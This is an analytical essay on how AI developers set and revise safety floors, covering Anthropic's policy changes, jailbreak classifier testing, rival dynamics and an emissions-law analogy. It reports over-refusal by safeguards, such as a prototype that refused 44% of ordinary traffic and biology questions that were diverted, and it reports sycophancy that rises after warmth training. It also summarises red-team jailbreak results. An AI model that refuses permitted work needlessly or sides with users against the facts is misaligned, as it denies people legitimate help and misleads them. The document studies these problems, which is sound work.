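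*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, collects many of the exchanges. When a critic complained in 2023 that the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. After the change, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic of the company, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, pointed out that a commitment is useful only if people can rely on it in unfavourable circumstances. He added that Anthropic had used this one to recruit staff who cared about safety and to dismiss critics.

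Some people who agreed that the floors were bad still criticized how Anthropic had handled its commitments. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but said it should answer for breaking its word. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who considers version 3.0 an improvement, conceded that the company and many of its staff had made the commitments sound much firmer than they turned out to be, and said this reflected "pretty poor judgement". So a developer that correctly concludes a floor was set wrongly may still owe something to the people who relied on it.

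The more serious objection here is that a target derived from acceptable risk can be right even if it is hard to reach. If a model could help a state programme build new weapons, and a hostile state could steal its weights, the danger is the same whether or not the developer knows how to stop the theft. The difficulty of stopping it shows only that nobody can yet possess such a model safely.

Anthropic largely concedes this in its new policy. In its recommendations for models past the upper thresholds, it still says that keeping the risk low would probably require security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. Anthropic found that it could not promise that level of security on its own, not that weaker security would be safe enough. This is a claim about scope, that the floor should apply to the whole industry rather than to one company, and it depends on what rivals would do if Anthropic stopped.

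Even in its new policy, Anthropic says it will try to avoid making its roadmap goals less ambitious simply because it couldn't achieve them. By the same reasoning, a developer shouldn't conclude that a safety floor was set wrongly, or lower it, simply because no candidate meets it.

### Karnofsky's replies and an outside assessment

Karnofsky denied that a voluntary pause had ever been a main purpose of these policies. He had seen them as a way to get safeguards built, try out rules that governments might later adopt, and build agreement about the risks. He wished the first RSP had given less of an impression that Anthropic would pause alone. When people asked what a commitment is worth if the company can revise it at any time, he answered that he had begun to push for version 3.0 in February 2025 and that it had taken a year of hard work. His answer shows that revision was slow, but the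 policy could still be revised by the people it was supposed to bind.

He also argued that a pause by one company would achieve little in the present political climate, and that it would make Anthropic look deluded and alarmist and encourage other developers. He could imagine circumstances in which a unilateral pause would be right, but had very little confidence that anyone could describe them precisely enough in advance to commit to them. Anthropic has since added that it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the policy doesn't require it, without specifying when it would do so.

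Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the commitment and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment but use an exception for cases where rivals went ahead, which would tempt it to understate the risk its own models added. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why, and offer other measures. They preferred the last option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than commitments the company wouldn't follow. They also noted that Anthropic had weakened only its plans for future safeguards, not the safeguards already in place.

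Although they supported the change, they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. This worried them less than it did others because they had never expected the company to pause. They also feared that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies would weaken those policies without offering any new transparency in return. Anthropic would still set its own goals and judge its own progress, and it could have promised more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

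Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also liked the emphasis on published risk reports. But he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows slowly and no single moment prompts alarm. A fixed threshold provides such a moment, while a risk report every few months can describe the same danger without obliging anyone to stop.

Much of the disagreement comes from using one number for two purposes. A floor can be a goal that directs a company's work, and Karnofsky gives good reasons why such a goal should be achievable. It can also be a limit on what the company may release, and then it has to be based on the harm, however hard it is to meet. A developer could separate the two by keeping its 2% cap on harmful compliance as the condition for release and giving its engineers the goal of getting from 3% to 2.5% by the summer. Anthropic kept the goals and moved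 the stricter limits into its advice to the industry. Its case shows that an out-of-reach limit makes a poor goal, but does not settle whether the company should release a model that exceeds that limit.

### How to tell a misset floor from an unready technology

The most important question is whether the harm behind the floor still occurs at the level the developer now proposes. In the invented example, the developer could raise its cap on harmful compliance from 2% to 3% so that candidate B passes. Before it does, people who don't know which model wrote which answer should read the 30 answers, out of 1,000, for which B was scored as harmful. If 20 are harmless summaries of public information, B's real rate is 1%, and the developer should fix the test and leave the cap alone. If most contain working malware, a 3% cap would allow the harm that the floor was meant to prevent.

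For catastrophic harms, nobody can count cases this way, so the developer has to argue from how the harm would happen. Someone who wants to lower the security floor for a very dangerous model would have to explain why state-level attackers wouldn't steal it, or couldn't do much with it if they did. Anthropic has offered no such argument, and it bases its recommendations to the industry on the opposite assumption.

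A developer can also check whether anyone else meets the floor. If a competitor's model passes the same tests, the floor is within reach and the fault probably lies in the developer's methods. The comparison only works if the models have similar abilities, because a weak model can meet a floor against help with biological weapons simply by knowing little biology. If nobody passes, the floor may be out of reach, or everyone may be using the same immature methods. The reasons for failure can help distinguish the two. Karnofsky thought that the measures needed to keep out the best-resourced states were incompatible with being a fast-moving AI company, and RAND expected that SL5 would need government help. Both views leave open the possibility that a slower organisation with state support could succeed, in which case the floor would be achievable, but not at a fast-moving company's pace.

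The developer should then check whether progress has stalled. If harmful compliance fell from 6% to 4% to 3% over the last three models, the technology is probably not ready yet, and 2% may be close. If it has stayed at 3% through several serious attempts with different methods, another attempt of the same kind is unlikely to help. A stall makes it more likely that the floor is out of reach for now, but it does not show whether the harm at 3% is acceptable.

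Anthropic had little evidence of a stall when it gave up its higher security floor. One of the goals in its February roadmap was to start "moonshot" research projects on unprecedented levels of security, and Anthropic reported on April 2 that it had launched them. The company may well have been right that these projects wouldn't succeed within two years, but that was a forecast, because the most ambitious work had not begun.

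A developer should run these checks on the floors its models pass as well as those they fail. Suppose three of its 20 floors are too strict and three are too lax. If it looks for mistakes only where a model has failed, it will correct the strict floors and never notice the lax ones, and the whole set will become looser even though each correction was justified.

If the harm no longer occurs at the proposed level, the developer should change the floor, whether or not anyone else can meet the old one. If the harm still occurs and others meet the floor, the developer should keep it and learn from them. The hard case is when the harm still occurs and nobody meets the floor. A developer that wants to release a model anyway should say it is asking for an exception, because calling the change a correction would imply that the harm no longer occurs.

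## Whether waiting produces a model that passes

Whether to make an exception depends largely on how long the developer would otherwise have to wait for a model that meets every floor. If one arrives next month, blocking candidate B leaves users with the worse incumbent for another month, but if none ever arrives, they keep it permanently. People who agree on every test result can therefore still disagree about B because they expect different waits.

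### A break-even rule

Let h₀ be the monthly harm from the incumbent, h₁ from the least-bad candidate and h* from a model that passes. Suppose the passing model arrives after Tb months if the developer blocks and after Ts months if it ships. Ts may be longer, because a developer that has shipped is under less pressure to finish the fix.

Now take some date H months away, after both arrivals. The total harm by then is

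- h₀Tb + h*(H − Tb) if the developer blocks
- h₁Ts + h*(H − Ts) if it ships.

Both totals contain h*H, which cancels. Blocking therefore does less harm when

(h₀ − h*)Tb < (h₁ − h*)Ts.

Each side of the condition is the extra monthly harm of using a failing model instead of a passing one, multiplied by the number of months people use it. With monthly harms of 10, 8 and 2, the condition is 8Tb < 6Ts, so blocking does less harm only if shipping would make the wait for a passing model more than a third longer. If blocking would produce a passing model in six months, the wait after shipping would have to be longer than eight months.

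The better the candidate, the more shipping it must delay the fix before blocking does less harm. If the candidate's monthly harm were 3 instead of 8, shipping would have to make the wait more than eight times as long. If it were 9.5, making the wait about 7% longer would be enough. If shipping causes no delay, blocking does more harm whenever the candidate is less harmful than the incumbent. Candidate B gives as many harmful answers as the incumbent, so if only those count, blocking is better if shipping delays the fix at all. If refusals and agreement with false claims also count, the delay has to be longer.

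### What the rule leaves out

The rule ignores how much users benefit from a model. If the developer withdrew the incumbent and h₀ fell to zero, the left side would be negative and blocking would always win, so the rule would argue against ever releasing anything. Subtracting each option's monthly benefit from its monthly harm fixes this. Suppose B and the passing model are each worth 3 units a month more to users than the incumbent. The net harms of the incumbent, B and the passing model are then 10, 5 and −1, and blocking now wins only if shipping delays the fix by more than 83%.

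The risk of irreversible harm can change the answer. If B also has a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of causing a disaster with a harm of 10,000, its expected monthly harm rises from 8 to 18, and blocking wins even if shipping causes no delay. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, expected monthly harm rises to just 9, and blocking wins only if shipping causes a delay of more than a seventh. Nobody can estimate such chances to within a factor of ten, so for disasters the rule is mainly useful for showing how much the answer depends on a guess.

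The developer is also uncertain how long each wait will be. Suppose it compares the harm from blocking and shipping over two years. If its floors are within reach, it expects to meet them in 6 months if it blocks or 12 if it ships, and blocking leads to 24 fewer units of harm. If they are out of reach, blocking leads to 2 more units of harm a month for 24 months, or 48 in total. Blocking therefore has lower expected harm only if the floors have more than a two-thirds chance of being within reach. In the earlier example, three serious failures reduced that chance to about a third, so this developer should ship.

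A developer can use tests to estimate some of the harms, but it has to estimate the wait for a passing model from how long similar problems took to solve.

### How jailbreak defences became cheaper

At first, Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks seriously interfered with answering ordinary requests. The company trains its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen requests and answers, on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

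*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and none found a *universal* jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all such questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. The team then expanded the list of harmless topics, added more varied training examples and reset the thresholds.

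On a sample of the testers' prompts, Claude gave a harmful answer about 14% of the time without classifiers and 0.5% with the prototype. The improved version gave harmful answers even less often and refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. If Anthropic had set caps of 5% on successful jailbreaks and 2% on refused traffic, the unguarded model would have exceeded the jailbreak cap, the prototype would have exceeded the refusal cap, and the improved version would have met both. The improved version's measured jailbreak rate may be too low, though, because the testers never attacked it directly.

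The better-known 2025 results come from a version that covered only chemical weapons. It cut successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% on a set of automated attacks. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in 5,000 conversations, and computing costs rose by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that in a week-long public test in February 2025, nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

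Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the next generation of classifiers. An "exchange" classifier reads each answer together with the question, which makes disguised requests easier to spot but costs more. To save money, the final system first runs a very cheap detector on Claude's internal activity and passes only about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier.

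| System | Computing cost relative to the previous generation | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses roughly 1% as much compute as running the model, and that wrongful refusals fell by 87%, from the 2025 figure of 0.38% to 0.05%. Compared with the previous-generation system in the paper's table, the drop is about a third, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two versions before it.

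The gain in robustness is also uncertain. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the previous generation. If the two were equally robust, a result at least this favourable would occur about one time in seven. The fall in the computing required is much too large to be due to chance.

The two papers are about a year apart, and for much of that time Anthropic was selling models with these classifiers. Releasing the models evidently didn't stop work on the classifiers. But the remaining faults harmed Anthropic itself, since it paid for the computing and the refusals annoyed its customers.

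### Pressure after a release

Anthropic also reduced refusals after releasing Claude Fable 5. When the model launched in June 2026, its safeguards blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed general access by "weeks or months". On August 7, about two months after the launch, an update cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional researchers gained little.

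Anthropic shipped something like candidate A, which refuses too much, and fixed it after release. A developer has a commercial reason to fix wrongful refusals, because people who get them complain or leave. People hurt by a harmful answer may never have used the model, and the person who asked for it won't complain. Shipping is therefore likely to delay a fix for harmful compliance more than a fix for refusals. This is a reason to prefer A to B if the developer is going to ship one of them.

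Another Fable 5 fix was faster but led to more refusals. On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on the model because Amazon researchers had found a way around its cyber safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. By the time access returned on July 1, the company had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding requests more often, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In biology, where it had two months instead of less than three weeks, Anthropic reduced refusals and, by its own tests, still blocked the dangerous requests. Two cases from one company are weak evidence, but they suggest that a short wait may only replace one shortfall with another.

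### What Astra improved together

GPT-6 Astra itself, without filters around it, was a Pareto improvement on harmful requests and needless refusals. In OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations drawn from real use, it also added fewer judgmental caveats than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5. Before the launch, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

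The jailbreak comparison may overstate the progress. For similar tests in Astra's system card, OpenAI used prompts that attacker models had written to defeat its earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognise particular attacks. Even if it resists 91.5% of jailbreaks, Astra would miss a floor that allowed 5% to succeed.

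The gain is also in the model itself, but users get the model with safeguards around it. After the August delay, OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. They could pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Astra could therefore meet a cap on wrongful refusals when tested alone but exceed it when tested with its safeguards. A developer should decide beforehand whether its floor applies to the model alone or to the model with safeguards.

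OpenAI credits new training techniques for the improvement in robustness. If that is right, a developer that blocks a release and only retests the old candidates shouldn't expect a similar gain. It has to keep training new candidates, and these can have new faults, such as Astra's less monitorable reasoning.

### Warmth and accuracy

Some behaviours still seem to conflict. For example, a developer might have one floor for supportive replies to distressed users and another for accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models on 1,617 conversations in which the replies had been rewritten to sound warmer (*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*). The models' error rate on factual and medical questions rose by 7.43 percentage points on average. It was 11 points higher than the original models' rate when users stated a false belief, and 11.9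 points higher when users said they were sad.

As a check, the team trained two of the models on the same conversations but with cold, direct replies. These models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that the warmth caused the errors. The version published in Nature in April 2026 has a slightly more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

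Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute that explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three models on 15,870 conversations, once with the original replies and once with warm ones. On many tests, training on the original replies lowered scores at least as much as training on the warm ones. Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics score, for example, fell from 0.39 to 0.25 with the original replies but rose to 0.41 with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the declines to the mismatch between casual conversations and the factual tests.

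The two studies may disagree partly because of model size. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold check on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, while two of the three models in the later study had only 8 billion. Small models may forget more regardless of the tone of the new data.

Shi and colleagues then built a smaller training set that matched the tests and varied the tone by subject: direct for mathematics, firm when the user is wrong, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. This avoided most of the damage. But their results suggest that warmth can still lower scores. On a test of whether a model sticks to what it believes under pressure, all three models scored lower when every reply in this set was warm than when the tone varied. Llama, for example, fell from 0.50 to 0.27 with warm replies but only to 0.42 with varied ones.

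Newer training only partly separates warmth from accuracy. The varied tone raised the share of Llama's answers that weren't sycophantic from 3.7% to 9.6%, so the model still sided with the user about nine times out of ten. It also cut the model's coding score from 0.43 to 0.32. A developer relying on this method to meet several floors at once would have reduced one fault and caused another.

Warmth may also weaken defences against misuse. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models refused openly harmful requests about as often as the originals. But Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that warmth training makes models easier to jailbreak. A developer that tested only harmful requests without jailbreaks wouldn't notice this. Cheung and Yang think the training data may be at fault, and propose training on examples that pair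 disagreeable users with warm, calming replies.

A more general method tries to prevent safety training from damaging other abilities in the first place. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, start with one layer of a model, whose weights W turn inputs K from general tasks into outputs WK. They allow only those safety updates Δ for which ΔK = 0. Then

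(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK,

so the layer treats those inputs exactly as before. In practice few directions are completely unused, so the method also allows changes in directions that general tasks barely use.

On two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the method improved safety with almost no loss in mathematics, coding or following instructions. But the guarantee covers only inputs like those in K, the set the developer chose to protect. A model could keep all its mathematical ability and still refuse more questions about medicines if the developer left such questions out of K.

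### The Clean Air Act of 1970

Car emissions offer a longer record of a standard that nobody could meet when it was set. In 1970, the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require 1975 model-year cars to emit at least 90% less hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide than 1970 models were allowed to. The chief Senate sponsor, Edmund Muskie, said industries would have to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time", as quoted in the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006).

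Carmakers said they could not comply. Their trade association told the Senate that manufacturers would have to shut down, and Lee Iacocca of Ford called the bill a threat to the entire American economy, according to quotations in *Clean Air Act of 1970* on the Cry Wolf Project's advocacy site.

The industry had made little progress without a binding standard. The inventor Eugene Houdry had a rudimentary catalytic converter by the late 1950s, but carmakers didn't seriously try to improve it until the 1970 Act, according to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls. Ts can evidently be very long when a producer can keep selling a product that fails.

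Congress let the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the standards for one year if, among other conditions, the companies had made every good-faith effort to meet them and showed that the technology wasn't available. Volvo, International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors applied for a suspension in 1972, and the EPA refused. All of them except Volvo challenged the refusal in the federal appeals court in Washington.

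Only one of about 500 test cars had met both limits, and none had covered the 50,000 miles over which a car had to comply, according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). The EPA had nonetheless predicted success by adjusting the companies' data for factors such as fuel, wear and replacement catalysts. The National Academy of Sciences had concluded that the necessary technology was not yet available, although it thought the larger manufacturers might succeed under certain conditions.

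The court accepted that the EPA could count technology still in development, but required a reasoned basis for its forecast. According to LexPlug's case summary, *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, a reasoned basis matters especially when an agency departs from expert findings, or when wrongly refusing a suspension is riskier than wrongly granting one. A wrong refusal could have stopped production in an industry that, by the court's figures, supported about 28% of the nonfarm workforce, while a wrong grant would have meant another year of dirtier new cars. The court still declined to order the suspension itself, according to ELR's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*.

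A developer can weigh its own two errors the same way, and the answer will probably be different for a cap on wrongful refusals than for a floor against help with biological weapons.

The deadline for the full reductions slipped, but the technology arrived. About 81% of new cars in 1975 had a catalyst that controlled hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. By 1981, 69% had a newer system, typically with a three-way catalyst, which also controlled nitrogen oxides, the third pollutant the law covered. The three-way catalyst removed more than 90% of each pollutant.

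Nitrogen oxides, the third pollutant, are the closest parallel to safety floors that cannot all be met at once. In the 1972 data, the EPA found that some companies' attempts to cut them increased the other two pollutants. The three-way catalyst resolved that conflict, but it also needed unleaded petrol, because lead made catalysts less effective, and electronic controls that kept the mixture of air and fuel within a narrow range.

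So the carmakers had a point about 1975, but they were wrong that the reductions were impossible. The case supports keeping a demanding standard more than it supports a full block, because companies kept selling new cars throughout. Congress had also chosen a target partly based on existing technology. The National Research Council defines a technology-forcing standard as one that can be met with methods already shown to work on an experimental scale, and by 1972 at least one car had passed. Holden Karnofsky, by contrast, saw no plausible way for Anthropic to meet its abandoned security targets in time without something like a pause.

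A developer can apply the same test to its own floors. Waiting is a reasonable bet if a research prototype already meets them all at an impractical cost, since costs often fall. If nothing has met them all even in a laboratory, the developer has little basis for estimating Tb.

### The missing failures

These cases probably make waiting look better than it is. Researchers publish a method when it works, and companies announce the floors their new models meet. A company that tries for a year to meet a floor and then drops it has little reason to tell anyone. Suppose developers set ten hard floors. They meet four and announce them all, but drop the other six and disclose only one of those failures. An outsider would see four successes in five attempts, or 80%, when the true rate is 40%.

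This is less of a problem for the Clean Air Act, because Congress couldn't drop a standard in secret, and the deadline, the applications and the test results were all public. But people remember it partly because it worked. A fair estimate would need a list of every comparable standard, including those that legislators repealed or never enforced.

Even a complete list of floors and dates would not give both Tb and Ts for the same model, and the break-even rule needs both. A developer reveals only Tb if it blocks the model and only Ts if it ships it. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a block need not last long. But nobody outside the company can tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra would have come later if OpenAI had shipped GPT-6.1 Astra.

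## What rivals change

The break-even rule compares only the developer's own models. But while the developer waits, both users and attackers can switch to another company's model. A developer that blocks a release alone may therefore lose users and influence to less careful companies without making the world safer.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic adds that this situation hasn't arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. The company made this argument when it dropped its earlier commitment to pause.

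### When users move to another model

In the invented example, the incumbent helps with 3% of harmful requests. Suppose it receives 100,000 of them a month and so gives 3,000 harmful answers. The developer blocks candidate B, and a tenth of the harmful requests move to a rival whose model helps with 5% of them. The incumbent now gives 2,700 harmful answers and the rival's model gives 500, so the total rises to 3,200. If the rival's model helps with only 2%, the total falls to 2,900. The developer can find out which case it is in by running its own tests on any model the rival sells.

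The argument from rivals is much stronger for misuse than for faults that affect honest users. Someone who wants malware will try several models and stay with the one that helps, so a block achieves little if a less safe model is easy to get. Most people whose false beliefs a model confirms weren't looking for that, so they benefit if the developer fixes the fault, whatever its rivals do. A model that takes harmful actions nobody asked for adds to the danger from rivals' models.

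Even for misuse, a second dangerous model can make things worse. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past a rival's safeguards and an independent 10% chance of getting past B's, an attacker with access to both has a 19% chance of getting past at least one. B would add no risk only if every attack that worked on B also worked on the rival's model.

### A two-developer example

Suppose two developers each have a model that fails a floor. A developer gains 3 in income and influence by releasing its model. Each release also does harm that lowers each developer's result by 2, for example because an attack hits everyone or the public loses trust in the whole industry. The table shows the first developer's result, then the second's.

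| | Second blocks | Second releases |
|---|---|---|
| First blocks | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| First releases | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If the second developer blocks, the first gets 3 − 2 = 1 by releasing and 0 by blocking. If the second releases, the first gets 3 − 2 − 2 = −1 by releasing and −2 by blocking. Releasing is better by 1 either way, and the same is true for the second developer. So both release and get −1, although both would have gotten 0 by blocking. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies that term to the AI companies.

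Adding developers makes the outcome worse without changing anyone's incentive. With five developers, each still does better by releasing, but if all five release, each ends up at 3 − 10 = −7.

Even in this dilemma, a lone block reduces harm. If the second developer releases, the first can still halve the total harm by blocking, from 8 to 4, but it ends up with −2 instead of −1. A developer that cared as much about the other's losses as its own would compare its gain of 3 from releasing with the total harm of 4 that its release causes, and would block whatever the other did. Concluding that a lone block makes the world no safer requires the further assumption that the rival's model takes over the blocked model's users and does the same harm to them.

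Two developers that face this choice repeatedly can also restrain each other. Each promises to block as long as the other does, and to release from then on if the other breaks the deal. A developer that breaks the deal gains 1 immediately but loses 1 at every later release, compared with keeping it, so the deal is worth keeping if both expect at least one more such decision on average. Each must also be able to see what the other is doing, which is hard when a company uses a new model only internally.

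Now suppose the second developer ignores the harm. It counts 3 for releasing and 0 for blocking, whatever the first developer does. The first can't change its choice by promising to block or threatening to release, because the second doesn't care about the harm that the first's release would cause. The second releases, and the first must choose between −2 and −1. If the first developer's frustrated users would switch to the second, the second would even prefer the first to block.

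Karnofsky thinks reality is closer to this version. When Anthropic's new policy came out in February 2026, he wrote that the prisoner's dilemma did not fit the current situation, because some companies not far behind the leaders would see one company's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He said this could change. He didn't name the companies, so outsiders can't easily check his claim about their motives. But if he is right about even one company with a model good enough to attract the others' users, a deal among the rest is much harder to keep.

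### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written down

OpenAI has a clause for this situation in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which it was rewriting in August 2026. The clause covers a rival that develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but only under four conditions, which OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also lists:

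- OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this.
- It judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and under the full clause it must also share information to support that claim.

A rumour about a rival's plans is therefore not enough, and the first careless company can't use such a clause to excuse itself. But rivals can also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions, because its Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models whenever it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't require a public announcement when this baseline changes the outcome.

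Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, responded to OpenAI's new safety framework by saying that "the race to the bottom is speeding up" (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). He accused AI companies of openly racing to build uncontrollable systems while admitting the risks. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said competitive pressure, not safety, governed the companies' decisions.

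Tegmark's statement was about the race as a whole, and the quoted part doesn't discuss the four conditions. The last condition does require OpenAI's safeguards to be better than its rival's, but they can be only slightly better, so the most careless company can still lower OpenAI's minimum. The condition on overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met that condition. The criticism is a fair warning about where the clause could lead, though OpenAI did try to guard against it.

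Anthropic's promises depend on how its rivals behave. Its promises for when it leads and for when its competitors are careful cover only "highly capable" models. These are models that could replace all of its research staff at a competitive cost or that seem to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Its promise about a competitor's better safeguard is not limited to these models.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises |
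|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay until it can |
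| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could add it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The argument from rivals describes a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. The table has no row for that situation, in which Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. The burden of proof also shifts, because under these commitments doubt about competitors counts against delay, whereas defenders of blocking count doubt about a model's safety against release. Doubt about competitors will be common because companies keep their plans secret. Karnofsky conceded that competitors' safeguards are very hard to assess, and said the commitments were meant to signal intentions more than to solve the coordination problem.

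Anthropic has separate rules for arguments based on *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds to what other available models already pose. The rules apply if Anthropic finds that systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry and it justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other companies' models. Its risk report must then compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

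If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, must explicitly approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide. These rules make the argument harder to use quietly, but they don't limit how much risk it can justify.

### How a relative standard can fall

Suppose five companies each sell a model that would enable the same attack, which would kill 100 people. If one company withdrew its model, the attacker would use another, so each company can truthfully report that its model adds no risk. But if all five withdrew their models, 100 people would live.

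Standards can also slip gradually. Suppose companies treat a 5% rise in overall risk as too small to matter, and each measures the rise from the level of risk already on the market. After ten releases that each add 5%, the risk is 63% higher, although nobody decided to accept an increase of that size.

Both companies avoid part of this problem by measuring some dangerous abilities against a fixed year, so a rival's later release can't make those abilities look ordinary. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help with known biological threats beyond what they could get from tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares its models with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. A developer could measure marginal risk the same way, by comparing every release with the market on one fixed date.

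A developer that matches careless rivals also undermines its main reason for competing, which is that the world is better off with a careful company among the leaders. If it drops its 2% cap and ships at 5% because a rival did, users are no safer with its model than with the rival's. It can still argue that its income pays for safety research and gives it influence over policy, but it should say what it expects to achieve so that others can check whether it does.

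### What restraint has cost so far

There is little evidence for the claim that a careful company loses influence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic, which he runs, has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. He also describes how restraint can increase influence. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies usually become more interested in the practice.

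Amodei thinks the leading company can best encourage good practices, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into a faster race towards superintelligence, and that it could also encourage good practices from second place. Neither has measured the two effects, so it isn't clear which is larger.

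A new test of the claim came on November 30, 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reports that Anthropic's shares rose more than 10% that day. The shares were recovering from a fall the week before, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, but investors evidently didn't panic.

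Rivals' behaviour during earlier delays is hard to interpret. After Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, OpenAI did so because US officials found that the model had capabilities similar to those that led the government to restrict Anthropic. This is evidence that governments can restrain a rival, but it doesn't show that rivals follow a good example.

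*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on September 12, nine days after OpenAI began releasing the delayed Astra. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra later that month. Google, whose AI chief had endorsed the slower pace, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. It may have planned those releases long before, and nobody outside the company knows whether it would have released fewer if OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra. Companies that cite a loss of influence could publish how many customers they lost during a delay and where those customers went.

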